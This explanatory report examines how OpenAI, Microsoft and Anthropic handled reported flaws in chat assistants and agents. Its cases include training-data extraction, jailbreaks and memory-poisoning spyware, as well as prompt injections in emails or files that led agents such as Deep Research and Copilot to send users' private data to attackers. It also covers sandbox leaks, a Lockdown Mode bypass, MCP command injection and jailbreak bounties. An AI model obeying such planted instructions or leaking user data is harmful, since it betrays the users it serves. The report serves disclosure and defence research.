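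By 2026 the problem was smaller but still there. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* describes breaking these systems as "much harder, though not impossible". Matt Fredrikson, another of the 2023 researchers, says in *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) that guardrails "remain a challenge and likely will for some time". The article also reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing requests as poetry.

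### Ten thousand passages of training data for $200

On 11 July 2023, a researcher at Google DeepMind who was working on an unrelated paper noticed that a certain kind of prompt made ChatGPT behave strangely. By the end of the month, his team realised that some of the resulting nonsense was text the model had memorised in training. They told OpenAI on 30 August, discussed the details with the company, and published on 28 November, 90 days after the report.

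In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of ChatGPT's training data for about $200 in fees. They estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many. The passages included personal information about dozens of people, and a person's information could appear even if they had never used ChatGPT.

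A model can also generate new text that only looks copied. To exclude such text, the researchers collected nine terabytes of web text and counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) appeared there word for word. To see how long a chance match could be, they tested news articles written after the collection and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. The count of 10,000 is probably too low, because it leaves out anything memorised from outside the nine terabytes.

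Earlier tests would have found little of the text ChatGPT had memorised. With the standard method, only 0.02% of its output matched the web text, a lower rate than for a much smaller model with no chat training. The new attack raised the rate about 150-fold. ChatGPT's chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

Around the time of publication, OpenAI began filtering out these prompts. The news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT now flagged them as a violation of its terms of service. Neowin, another news site, checked the terms and found no mention of such prompts, only a ban on automated data extraction.

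The research team had warned that a filter of this kind would be easy to add and would not solve the problem. They distinguished an exploit, which is one way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes the attack possible. Here the exploit was a type of prompt, and the vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised a good deal of its training data and that an odd input could make it stop acting as an assistant. They compared the filter to a firewall that rejects any web request containing a certain database command. The firewall stops one attack, but the program behind it is still badly written, and an attacker can look for another wording.

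In January 2024, engineers at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its own products, found that OpenAI's filter caught only the form of prompt that the earlier paper had emphasised. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) report in *Bye Bye Bye* that they used a slight variation to extract memorised text from GPT-3.5 and also from GPT-4, which the earlier paper had not covered. The text they recovered, from a software manual and the Bible, was harmless.

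The Dropbox engineers wrote to OpenAI's disclosure address on 24 January. OpenAI asked them to wait 90 days before publishing and soon confirmed that they had found security vulnerabilities. By 29 January, the engineers had tried the variation again and found that OpenAI was blocking it too. OpenAI let them publish on 19 March, before the 90 days were over. Dropbox's importance as a customer may have helped, though it used the same kind of email address as anyone else. The engineers had also reported that some short requests could keep OpenAI's servers busy for many minutes. OpenAI never confirmed this as a bug, but it added a time limit.

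OpenAI responded quickly and courteously, but its fix was a second filter on top of the first. The company had blocked two exploits in about two months, and the memorised text was presumably still in the models.

### When the vendor's own secret was at risk

OpenAI and Google treat the design of their models as confidential. In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that outsiders could recover part of this design through the API, the interface that lets developers' programs use a model. For less than $20, they copied the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Its dimensions reveal the model's width, the number of values in that internal state, which is often related to the model's overall size.

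The researchers also worked out the width of GPT-3.5, for under $200, and estimated that copying its final layer would cost less than $2,000. A single layer is a small part of a model and would not let a competitor run a copy, but nobody had previously extracted exact parameters from a commercial language model of this kind.

OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand and helped confirm the results, and the researchers agreed to delete the data. They told every vulnerable service they knew of, along with several popular services that were not vulnerable to this exact attack. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder and more expensive. These defences were in place by the time the findings were published, whereas the leak Rehberger reported had stayed open for another eight months.

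This case is only weak evidence that vendors move faster to protect their own secrets than their users' data. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, so they were hardly outsiders to these two vendors. The fix was also fairly easy, because the companies only had to restrict some technical options that few ordinary users would miss. Dropbox got its filter within five days, even though the text at risk belonged to other people. Willison (2026) later noted another paper on extracting vendors' secrets, in this case the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the changes of 2024 did not end this line of attack.

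### A safety issue until someone showed the theft

In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory so that users would not have to repeat facts about themselves in every chat. That May, Rehberger reported that a prompt injection could plant false memories in it. OpenAI closed the ticket as a model safety issue rather than a security concern, according to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

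Rehberger returned in June with a full demonstration. He showed that an attacker could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it send the attacker everything the user typed and everything it answered, even in later conversations. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) describes the result as long-term spyware in the ChatGPT app for Mac. OpenAI fixed the leak in September, and Rehberger presented it at a conference on 20 September.

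OpenAI's first decision, to close the May report, was defensible because a false memory on its own sends nothing to anyone, and the report did not yet show stolen data. But the full attack also relied on the image leak of April 2023, which OpenAI already knew about when it closed the ticket. It had added an address check to the website in December but left it out of the Mac app. A reviewer who asked what else a planted memory might do could have connected the two problems.

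The repair covered only the leak. The security company Vulcan Cyber quotes Rehberger as saying that a website or an untrusted document could still write to ChatGPT's memory. In December 2024, the security firm Tenable tried to report another way to do this and first got an automatic reply. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* still listed no solution when it was published.

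In 2024, OpenAI also rejected a report of a flaw that did not involve a model, so the novelty of language models doesn't explain all of these responses. A developer named Pereira Vieito found that the ChatGPT app for Mac stored conversations unencrypted in a folder that any other program on the computer could read. This exposed private data, which is the kind of problem conventional bug bounties exist for. OpenAI marked his report "Not Applicable" because, it said, an attacker would need physical access to the machine, but malicious software could also have read the files. Moonlock's *ChatGPT for macOS allowed any malware to access your chats* recounts that he disagreed with OpenAI and posted the flaw on social media. After The Verge, a technology news site, asked OpenAI about it, the company released a version that encrypted the conversations, according to the security company Bitdefender.

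| Flaw | Reported | First human reply | Vendor's classification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation leak through images | 9 April 2023 | Within the month | "Won't fix" | Partial fix in December 2023, which the finder tested |
| Automated jailbreaks | Late July 2023 | Within days, through the press | None announced | Printed examples blocked, new ones still worked |
| Extraction of training data | 30 August 2023 | Before publication, date undisclosed | None announced | One form of prompt blocked |
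| Extraction of training data, variation | 24 January 2024 | Soon after the report | Security vulnerability | Blocked by 29 January, which the finders tested |
| Extraction of a model's final layer | Before March 2024 | Before the extraction | Approved research | OpenAI and Google changed their APIs |
| False memories | May 2024, full attack in June | Date undisclosed | Model safety issue at first | Leak closed in September, memories still open to attack |
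| Unencrypted conversations | 2024 | Date undisclosed | "Not Applicable" | Encrypted after a journalist's enquiry |

None of the finders' accounts mentions a payment. Nearly everything known about the fixes comes from the finders or from journalists, so companies probably made most of them without announcing them. The sample is skewed because people write up reports that led to a good paper or made them angry. If OpenAI fixed a reported flaw in a week and paid the finder, there might be no public record of it.

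### Does a 90-day deadline suit a language model?

OpenAI asked Dropbox for 90 days, so by early 2024 at least one AI company had adopted the 90-day disclosure convention from ordinary software. The convention fits these cases badly, though, because blocking an exploit and repairing a vulnerability take very different amounts of time.

Ninety days is a generous amount of time to block an exploit. OpenAI took five days to block the Dropbox variation, and customers didn't have to install anything. A long wait is also risky when other people can find the same flaw. By early August 2023, before OpenAI had heard from Nasr and colleagues, several others had noticed and posted about the same odd behaviour in ChatGPT, without realising that the output was training data. Samoilenko's version of the image leak was public within days of Rehberger's report.

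Ninety days is probably too short to repair the vulnerability. A vendor that wanted ChatGPT to memorise less might have to clean the data and train a new model, and nobody in 2023 knew how to make a model resist automated jailbreaks. It can even be unclear what would count as a repair. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) points out that older attacks had precise goals, such as making a classifier mislabel as many images as possible, while work on language models relies on very general definitions, such as that a model should not produce outputs that can harm others. A researcher and a vendor could argue for a long time about whether a model meets that standard.

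Microsoft closed the image leak with a setting, so the fix required neither a new model nor a research breakthrough. A 90-day disclosure deadline would have expired on 8 July 2023, more than five months before OpenAI's first partial fix. Such deadlines are meant to prevent delays like this, but the leak was already public in April, so the threat of publication probably would not have hurried OpenAI much.

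Vulnerabilities are harder to fix in models that people download. Breitenbach and Wood found that their attack also worked on popular open models, and a filter on OpenAI's servers does not protect a company that runs its own copy of one of these models. Nasr and colleagues sent their findings to the makers of the open models they had studied, but the makers cannot change copies already downloaded.

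### Should researchers publish a flaw that nobody can fix?

Zou and colleagues decided to publish. They argued that their method was simple and that any determined team would have found it. Handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so they expected the paper to do little additional harm. Metz reported that they held back some of their working examples, but they also released the code to make new ones, so this probably stopped only imitators who were unwilling to run the code.

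The Dropbox engineers built on the published training-data attack, and through them OpenAI learned within two months that its filter could be bypassed. Publication also let other customers test their own products. Someone who wanted to extract personal data could have used the paper too, and the researchers waited to publish it until they believed that was safe.

The argument that one more jailbreak does little harm has held up less well. Zou and colleagues made it only for "the time being", because they expected the risks to grow once models acted on their own. In 2023 a successful jailbreak mostly got a chatbot to write things that a patient person could have found elsewhere. By April 2026, according to The Star, Anthropic was restricting a model to a small number of organisations because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. If jailbreaks have also become harder to find,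 as AI Frontiers reports, then publishing a working one helps attackers more than it did in 2023.

Researchers can still publish that a weakness exists, which models have it and how often an attack succeeds, while giving the working inputs only to the vendors. This approach depends on the vendor reading the report. Pereira Vieito had found a flaw that OpenAI could fix, but he went public because the company had turned him away.

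## How are flaws in AI assistants and agents handled?

In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading websites and documents and then writes a report. Users could also connect it to Gmail and have it read their email. Because that included messages from strangers, a prompt injection in one email could expose the rest of the mailbox. People who found such a flaw could describe it as theft of private data, which none of the policies in Piao and colleagues' survey excluded.

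### ShadowLeak and the first repair

On 18 June 2025 the security firm Radware reported to OpenAI a flaw of this kind in its Deep Research agent. In Radware's *ShadowLeak*, Zvika Babo, Gabi Nakibly and Maor Uziel describe an attacker sending an email with instructions that a human reader cannot see. When the user later asks Deep Research to go through the day's mail, the agent finds an employee's name and home address in another message and sends them to the attacker. The agent refused the researchers' first attempts, but their final version worked every time in repeated tests. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or the employer's network could not catch it.

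After Rehberger's 2023 report, OpenAI began checking image URLs, but Radware found no comparable check on the URLs that Deep Research opened on its own. ChatGPT's Mac app had lacked the image check in 2024, so this was at least the second time that one ChatGPT product lacked a protection that another had.

Radware filed its report on Bugcrowd, which passed it to OpenAI the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, which found out for itself that the attack had stopped working. The fix took six or seven weeks, much faster than the eight months for which the image leak stayed open. OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability and marked it as resolved on 3 September, 77 days after the report.

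heise online's *ShadowLeak* criticises OpenAI for this sparse feedback and also for what its chief executive, Sam Altman, left out of a public warning. In mid-July, when OpenAI launched another product called ChatGPT Agent, Altman wrote that a malicious email could make the model leak data. He did not mention that the company already had a report of exactly that. The criticism is only partly fair, since he could hardly have described an unfixed flaw without helping attackers. But his warning came with the launch of a new product, and people already using Deep Research with their Gmail had little reason to think it applied to them.

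Radware (2025) announced the flaw on 18 September, two weeks after OpenAI acknowledged it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*, OpenAI's spokesperson told Bloomberg that researchers often test its systems in adversarial ways and that the company welcomes these tests because they help it improve.

### ZombieAgent and the second repair

The agent in ShadowLeak sent out stolen data by adding it to a web link and opening the link. OpenAI responded by barring ChatGPT from altering links before opening them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026).

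On 26 September, eight days after the ShadowLeak announcement, Babo reported a way to leak data through links that ChatGPT did not alter, which he called ZombieAgent. Radware's *ZombieAgent* lists harms well beyond those in the first report. An attacker could take data from Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive or GitHub. A shared file could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak each new conversation. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by keeping the memory and the connected accounts apart, but the separation had a gap. The attack could also collect addresses from the victim's inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same email to all of them. In another test, the researchers altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

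According to Radware's timeline, Bugcrowd asked for more details within two hours of the report and confirmed on 30 September, four days after the report, that it had reproduced the attack. The report then went to OpenAI. Four weeks later Radware asked for an update, and Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report. The timeline contains no message from OpenAI to the finders. Radware published on 8 January 2026.

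An assistant can leak private data through a prompt injection only if it can read the data, reads the attacker's text and can send data out. No vendor can yet make a model reliably ignore the attacker's text, and an assistant that can't read its user's mail is of little use for sorting it, so vendors are left with restricting how the assistant sends data out. OpenAI's first fix limited what ChatGPT could do to a link but still let it open links that a stranger had sent. Radware got around the fix by finding another way to use those links.

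*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that since the second repair, ChatGPT follows a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has typed it into the chat. This repair is better than the first because it usually prevents the attacker's server from receiving anything, however cleverly the email is worded. It is still limited, since a page in a public index isn't necessarily trustworthy.

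The same article compares such repairs to a highway guardrail built after a small car has crashed, which may not stop a lorry. OpenAI could probably have restricted the choice of links in August, which might have prevented the second report. But people want an assistant to open the links in their mail, so the stricter rule makes the product less useful, and a company that has seen only one attack may reasonably try a less restrictive repair first. That choice left users who had connected their mail exposed to some version of this theft for another four months, from ShadowLeak's repair in early August to ZombieAgent's in mid-December.

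### Lockdown Mode and two more ways out

In February 2026 OpenAI offered some customers a more thorough solution. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits or turns off the features connecting ChatGPT to the web and other services. OpenAI first offered it to organisations, then extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's help page, Lockdown Mode limits the outgoing requests that a prompt injection could use to steal data, but does not keep injections out of the material ChatGPT reads.

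Willison (2026) approves of this design because its restrictions are fixed rules, whereas a model that judges whether a request is safe can itself be fooled. He also points out that the setting implies ChatGPT without it does not offer robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, replied that the mode suits people at elevated risk, for whom losing some features is worthwhile. Both may be right. Most users would probably not give up web access to prevent an attack they have never heard of, but they can't easily judge the trade without knowing how often such leaks are found.

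On 20 February, a week after the announcement, OpenAI finished fixing a flaw that could leak data from ChatGPT without using links. ChatGPT can run small programs in an isolated environment that is supposed to have no direct connection to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that a connection existed anyway, and that a single malicious prompt could use it to leak the user's messages and uploaded files. The maker of a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share, could also exploit it. Check Point, a security firm, published its findings on 30 March.

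OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026). This is possible, because the company that runs the environment can inspect it far more easily than an outsider can. But outsiders cannot check the claim, and it matters to the researchers who report flaws because bounty programmes generally pay nothing for a flaw the vendor already knows about. The claim also suggests that OpenAI fixes equally serious flaws that the public would never hear about unless an outsider also found them.

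Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point found a gap in Lockdown Mode. When ChatGPT writes a web page, it can show the user a preview, and that preview could open a window that Lockdown Mode did not restrict. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* describes how an attacker could use the window to steal a conversation, show a fake login page or offer malware disguised as an update. In ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app, the attacker could steal a conversation without the user clicking anything, as long as the user was chatting with a custom GPT the attacker had prepared.

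On 18 September 2026 OpenAI removed the two permissions that had allowed the attack, and Check Point's researchers repeated it and found that it no longer worked. They published their findings in early November. The bypass doesn't refute Willison's case for fixed rules. The rules worked as designed, but they covered only the routes OpenAI's engineers had thought of, and an oversight like that is easier to fix than a model's susceptibility to manipulation. However, the people affected were those who had given up features specifically to be safe.

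Bukhteyev had found a different kind of leak earlier in the year, which Check Point Research published on 8 September. ChatGPT's agents work in separate containers, isolated spaces on OpenAI's servers, but the containers could all reach one internal service. An attacker could use that service to pass instructions from their own account to an agent working in someone else's. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the agent could then hand over the victim's private data. The leak depended partly on the model following the attacker's instructions, but one customer should never have been able to reach another customer's session. The March 2023 bug that showed some users other people's conversation titles was also a failure to keep customers' accounts separate.

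The channel was already closed by the time Check Point finished its report, according to *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service. This fix should last longer than the restrictions on links because attackers can't use a service that no longer exists, provided that no other service has the same fault.

### Copilot's flaws get public identifiers

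Microsoft's Copilot has had very similar flaws, which Microsoft has documented better. In 2026 the security firm Varonis published three attacks on Copilot, each of which required the victim to click once on a legitimate-looking link. The second, SearchLeak, affected the version that companies use. It could silently extract emails, security codes, calendar entries and stored files, according to Varonis' account at the Cloud Security Alliance. Microsoft gave it the identifier CVE-2026-42824 and its highest severity rating, critical. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft patched its servers in early June, before Varonis published on 15 June, and that administrators did not need to take any action.

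The third attack, on the consumer version, took much longer to fix. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) says that the firm reported it in December 2025 and that Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026, about eight months later. In tests, Copilot found an email containing a password and could send such material to an outside server, even if the user closed the tab immediately. A related flaw let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft rated the combination 8.8 out of 10 and assigned it CVE-2026-24301.

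Varonis waited far longer than the usual 90 days to publish and thanked Microsoft for its collaboration. It does not explain the delay in its account. Microsoft had three separate vulnerabilities to repair, which would explain some of the delay, but the attack could expose mail and calendars for the whole period. Project Zero would have published it in the spring.

Rehberger also reported a set of Copilot flaws to Microsoft in 2025. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that Microsoft has patched them under CVE-2026-24299. They included an attack that both planted memories and stole data, as his 2024 attack on ChatGPT had.

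The table lists these eight cases. It leaves out payments because no amount is confirmed for any of them, although *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a public Bugcrowd record, shows a $2,000 reward from OpenAI for a report of data leaking between users.

| Flaw and vendor | Reported | First human reply | Vendor's classification | Fix, and who confirms it | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak, OpenAI | 18 June 2025 | From OpenAI on 3 September | Vulnerability | Early August 2025, Radware | Radware's report |
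| ZombieAgent, OpenAI | 26 September 2025 | From Bugcrowd within two hours | None announced, though Bugcrowd reproduced it | 16 December 2025, Radware | Radware's report |
| Leak from the code environment, OpenAI | No confirmed date | No confirmed date | Problem already known internally | 20 February 2026, OpenAI | Check Point's report |
| Channel between accounts, OpenAI | No confirmed date | No confirmed date | None announced | By September 2026, OpenAI | Check Point's report |
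| Lockdown Mode bypass, OpenAI | No confirmed date | No confirmed date | None announced | 18 September 2026, Check Point's retest | Check Point's report |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft | No confirmed date | No confirmed date | Critical vulnerability | Early June 2026, Microsoft | CVE-2026-42824 |
| CoSnitch, Microsoft | December 2025 | No confirmed date | Vulnerability, 8.8 out of 10 | 18 August 2026, Varonis | CVE-2026-24301 |
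| Rehberger's Copilot flaws, Microsoft | 2025 | No confirmed date | Vulnerability | No confirmed date, Rehberger | CVE-2026-24299 |

OpenAI and Microsoft fixed all eight flaws, a marked change from 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI answered "won't fix" and "Not Applicable" to reports of exposed conversations. The table makes the companies look somewhat more responsive than they are. Security firms usually wait for a fix before they publish, so a report that a vendor is still ignoring would be missing. Even so, researchers no longer seem to have much trouble getting these companies to recognise a stolen mailbox as a security problem.

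In these cases, faster repair did not come with more public disclosure. Microsoft issued a CVE, a public identifier, for CoSnitch but took eight months to fix it, while OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in under two months but left the announcement to Radware. Only three repair times are known, too few to say which company is faster. The companies differ more consistently in public notice, since Microsoft issued CVEs in all three of its cases, while the finder's report was the only notice in OpenAI's five. However, a channel between two customers' accounts seems to qualify for a CVE under OpenAI's own policy.

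### What users lose by a silent fix

The usual defence of a silent fix is that users of a hosted service have nothing to install. Issuing an advisory for every filter adjustment would also send administrators many notices they could do nothing about. TechRadar's article on CoSnitch adds that it may be for the best that Microsoft did not disclose how it fixed the flaw, given how the researchers had found it.

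This defence works if blocking the attack also undoes its damage, which is doubtful for CoSnitch. Varonis found that Copilot's memory never expires and that a planted instruction survives a password change and even re-enrolment of the device, so it stays until the user deletes it in the memory settings. The patch could have left in place any instruction planted before 18 August. Microsoft may have removed such instructions itself, but Varonis does not mention it. TechRadar's advice that users have nothing to do is correct for the software, but users may still need to delete planted instructions, and those who never hear of the flaw have no reason to look for them.

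People and companies whose data may have been stolen also need to know which product was vulnerable and between which dates. Someone whose mailbox contained passwords might want to change them, and a company might have to work out whose personal details were in the exposed files.

They would also like to know whether anybody used the flaw. Radware saw no sign of an attack through ShadowLeak, Varonis saw none through CoSnitch, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the leak from ChatGPT's code environment. But Radware itself argues that customers couldn't see ShadowLeak because the data left from OpenAI's servers, and Varonis says that planting a memory leaves nothing in the logs that a customer's security tools inspect. Finders who can't see the traces of an attack can't rule one out. OpenAI and Microsoft run the servers and can check much more easily, so a statement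 from them would be stronger evidence.

An advisory could give the dates, the kind of data at risk and the result of that check without explaining the attack or the repair. Microsoft's three identifiers show that a vendor can issue public notices for a hosted AI product, which Cattell and colleagues found to be rare in 2024. The worry about too many notices is reasonable for small changes to filters, but it hardly applies to a flaw that exposed people's email. To avoid overloading administrators, a vendor could announce only the flaws that exposed private data or left something behind in an account.

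Without advisories, the public depends on the finders for information, and most finders in the table are companies that sell protection against these attacks. Radware presented ShadowLeak in a press release as the first vulnerability of its type in ChatGPT. In both of its reports, Radware advertised a webinar and invited readers to try a product for protecting agents. Varonis ends its account of CoSnitch by offering a demonstration. Publicity probably pays for much of the research, since nobody has confirmed a bounty for any of these flaws. It also gives finders a reason to use memorable names and alarming descriptions.

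Readers can correct for this by looking for confirmation from someone with no commercial reason to exaggerate the flaw. Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent, Microsoft gave CoSnitch a high severity rating, and OpenAI acknowledged ShadowLeak, so the basic facts are sound. Claims about how many people were in danger, or how easily an attack could spread through a whole company, have not been confirmed in this way, because the researchers tested on accounts they had set up for the purpose.

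### Coding agents on the user's own computer

Most coding agents, such as Claude Code, run on the developer's own machine, where they edit files and execute commands, so the argument that users have nothing to install does not apply to them. A fix protects developers only once the new version is installed. Those who have turned off automatic updates, or whose employers approve each version first, need a notice to know that an update is urgent. As with other installed software, a silent fix leaves them without that notice. It can even help attackers, who may compare the two versions to work out what the vendor fixed.

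In August 2026 the security firm Novee reported flaws in coding agents whose patches were repeatedly bypassed, much as had happened with ChatGPT's handling of links. A coding agent has to run commands to be useful, and if a vendor blocks one dangerous command, or one way of writing it, the agent can still run others. The more durable remedy is again to restrict what the agent can access, as David C recommends. This is less convenient for developers, because the agent has to ask permission more often.

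Such a sequence also makes it unclear what counts as a new flaw. ZombieAgent could be seen as an incomplete repair of ShadowLeak or as a separate vulnerability, and Bugcrowd treated it as a new report. Anthropic can treat a new Claude Code report as a duplicate if a fix is already planned. This rule saves the company from paying repeatedly for one weakness, but it gives researchers little reason to check whether a patch works, even though the original finder exposed the weakness of OpenAI's first repair by looking at it again.

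### Who should secure the Model Context Protocol?

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Any application that supports MCP can use a tool written to the standard. Researchers told Anthropic that the protocol had a design flaw, and Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected.

The disagreement is as much about responsibility as about technology. An application can use MCP to start a tool on the user's computer by running a command. This is normal for software, and it is safe as long as the user or the developer chooses the command. But if the application lets a stranger influence the command, for instance through a web form or a prompt injection, the stranger can run their own program.

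One can argue in Anthropic's defense that the application's developer made the mistake. A protocol for starting tools has to be able to start programs, and removing that ability would break tools that work properly. The protocol's designers cannot know which commands are legitimate in someone else's product, but the product's developer does, and also knows who can change the settings. Similarly, when a website is open to SQL injection, people normally blame the website's developer rather than the makers of the database.

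Researchers can answer that a dangerous default spreads because every developer who builds on the protocol has to discover the risk separately, and some will not. One change to the protocol, or to the standard code that developers copy, could protect products whose makers have never heard of the problem, much as the library patch of March 2023 did. If each application has to be fixed separately, each also needs its own report and CVE, and the finder may have to contact dozens of companies.

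The database precedent partly supports both sides. Developers are responsible for using a database safely, but they can do so because its makers gave them a way to keep commands separate from a stranger's text. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could still let the protocol start programs but make the standard code refuse unfamiliar commands unless a developer deliberately allows them. That would not protect an application whose developer allows every command, and it would somewhat inconvenience developers who were already careful.

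Calling the behaviour expected means that the protocol works as its designers intended, but leaves open whether they should have designed it that way. Under CERT/CC's broad definition, software can have a vulnerability even when it works as intended. A vendor that uses a narrower definition can close the report without disputing the researchers' findings, and developers who took no part in the exchange are then left to protect the protocol's users.

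## How are reports of jailbreaks handled?

Jailbreaks, such as getting a model to explain how to build a weapon, have different reporting channels from security flaws that let an attacker steal a user's email. Depending on the vendor, someone who finds a jailbreak can apply to join a private bounty program, write to a general safety email address or click a thumbs-down button under the answer.

### Why vendors treat jailbreaks separately

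The people a jailbreak puts at risk may never have used the product, whereas the owner of a stolen mailbox is a customer who can complain or cancel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models so they can design explosives and plan attacks. The victims of such an attack would probably never learn which model the attackers had used, so they could hardly pressure its vendor.

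Jailbreaks can also be very numerous. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from Sol. They also write that research by one of them combined simple published techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A vendor that paid $50,000 for each of 200 jailbreaks would owe $10 million, and someone might still break the model the following week.

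Publishing details of a jailbreak is also riskier than publishing details of a data leak. Once a vendor has fixed a flaw that leaks users' email, publishing the details mostly serves to warn users. A jailbreak that one vendor has blocked may still work on other vendors' models, so publishing it could help attackers. Private reports are awkward to handle too, because the proof that a jailbreak works is the model's dangerous answer. Someone doing triage can confirm a data leak by checking whether the data arrived, but has to know the biology to confirm that a model gave useful advice about a pathogen, and nobody can safely try out the instructions.

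### The private bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid part of this difficulty by setting the questions themselves. Accepted participants get a fixed list of questions about biological threats and look for a jailbreak that makes the model answer them. The company can work out beforehand what a dangerous answer would contain.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) announced such a contest for ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025, and its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) announced another for GPT-5 on 5 September. Both had ten levels and covered chemistry as well as biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten answers with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The prompt had to work from a new chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top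 reward in April 2026 for only five answers. OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing programme on 9 July, starting with GPT-5.6.

Cutting the list from ten questions to five could make the prize much easier to win. If a jailbreak had an independent 80% chance of getting each answer, it would get all ten on one pass about 11% of the time, and all five about 33% of the time. But a jailbreak that works on one question is probably more likely to work on the others, and OpenAI may have chosen harder questions for the later round, so the later contest wasn't necessarily easier.

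Anthropic's bounties test its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block harmful material. The first round, in August 2024, offered up to $15,000, according to Axios. Anthropic ran another in May 2025 and moved the participants to a new programme as soon as that round ended. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

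| Vendor and date | What participants attack | Top reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Unreleased classifiers | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Classifiers on its latest model | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $25,000 |
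| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | $50,000 |

OpenAI offered its rewards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 for the first universal jailbreak. Anyone who found a second one could get only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion, and so had less reason to report it. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, and pays more if the model's answers are more detailed and accurate. In its July announcement, OpenAI offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and no longer says "first", so it may have dropped that condition.

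These payments are high compared with ordinary bug bounties. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that from November, a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Only exceptional findings earn as much as $100,000, or $172,000 with all bonuses. OpenAI therefore offers more for a universal biological jailbreak than for most critical vulnerabilities in ChatGPT.

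Applicants to OpenAI's program submit their name, affiliation and experience, and they need a ChatGPT account. Anthropic reviews applications continuously and invites successful applicants through HackerOne. It then gives them free access to a version of its latest model that they may attack, so they should not have to worry that Anthropic will suspend them for it. Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement. In 2025 Anthropic said it limited participation so that it could answer submissions promptly. Vetting also keeps the questions away from strangers, who could use them to learn what the two companies consider most dangerous.

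Neither company's description of its current programme gives the number of submissions, the number of accepted jailbreaks or the total paid. Anthropic calls its earlier bounties successful. That could mean participants found many jailbreaks, which Anthropic then blocked, or found almost none.

### Reporting a jailbreak without an invitation

The bounties suit people who set out to break a particular model. A researcher who finds a jailbreak while working on something else has to apply to the programme first, and the finding may not qualify. For its bounty, Anthropic judges a jailbreak by the model's answers to biological questions, for instance, so one that works only for chemical weapons would probably earn nothing.

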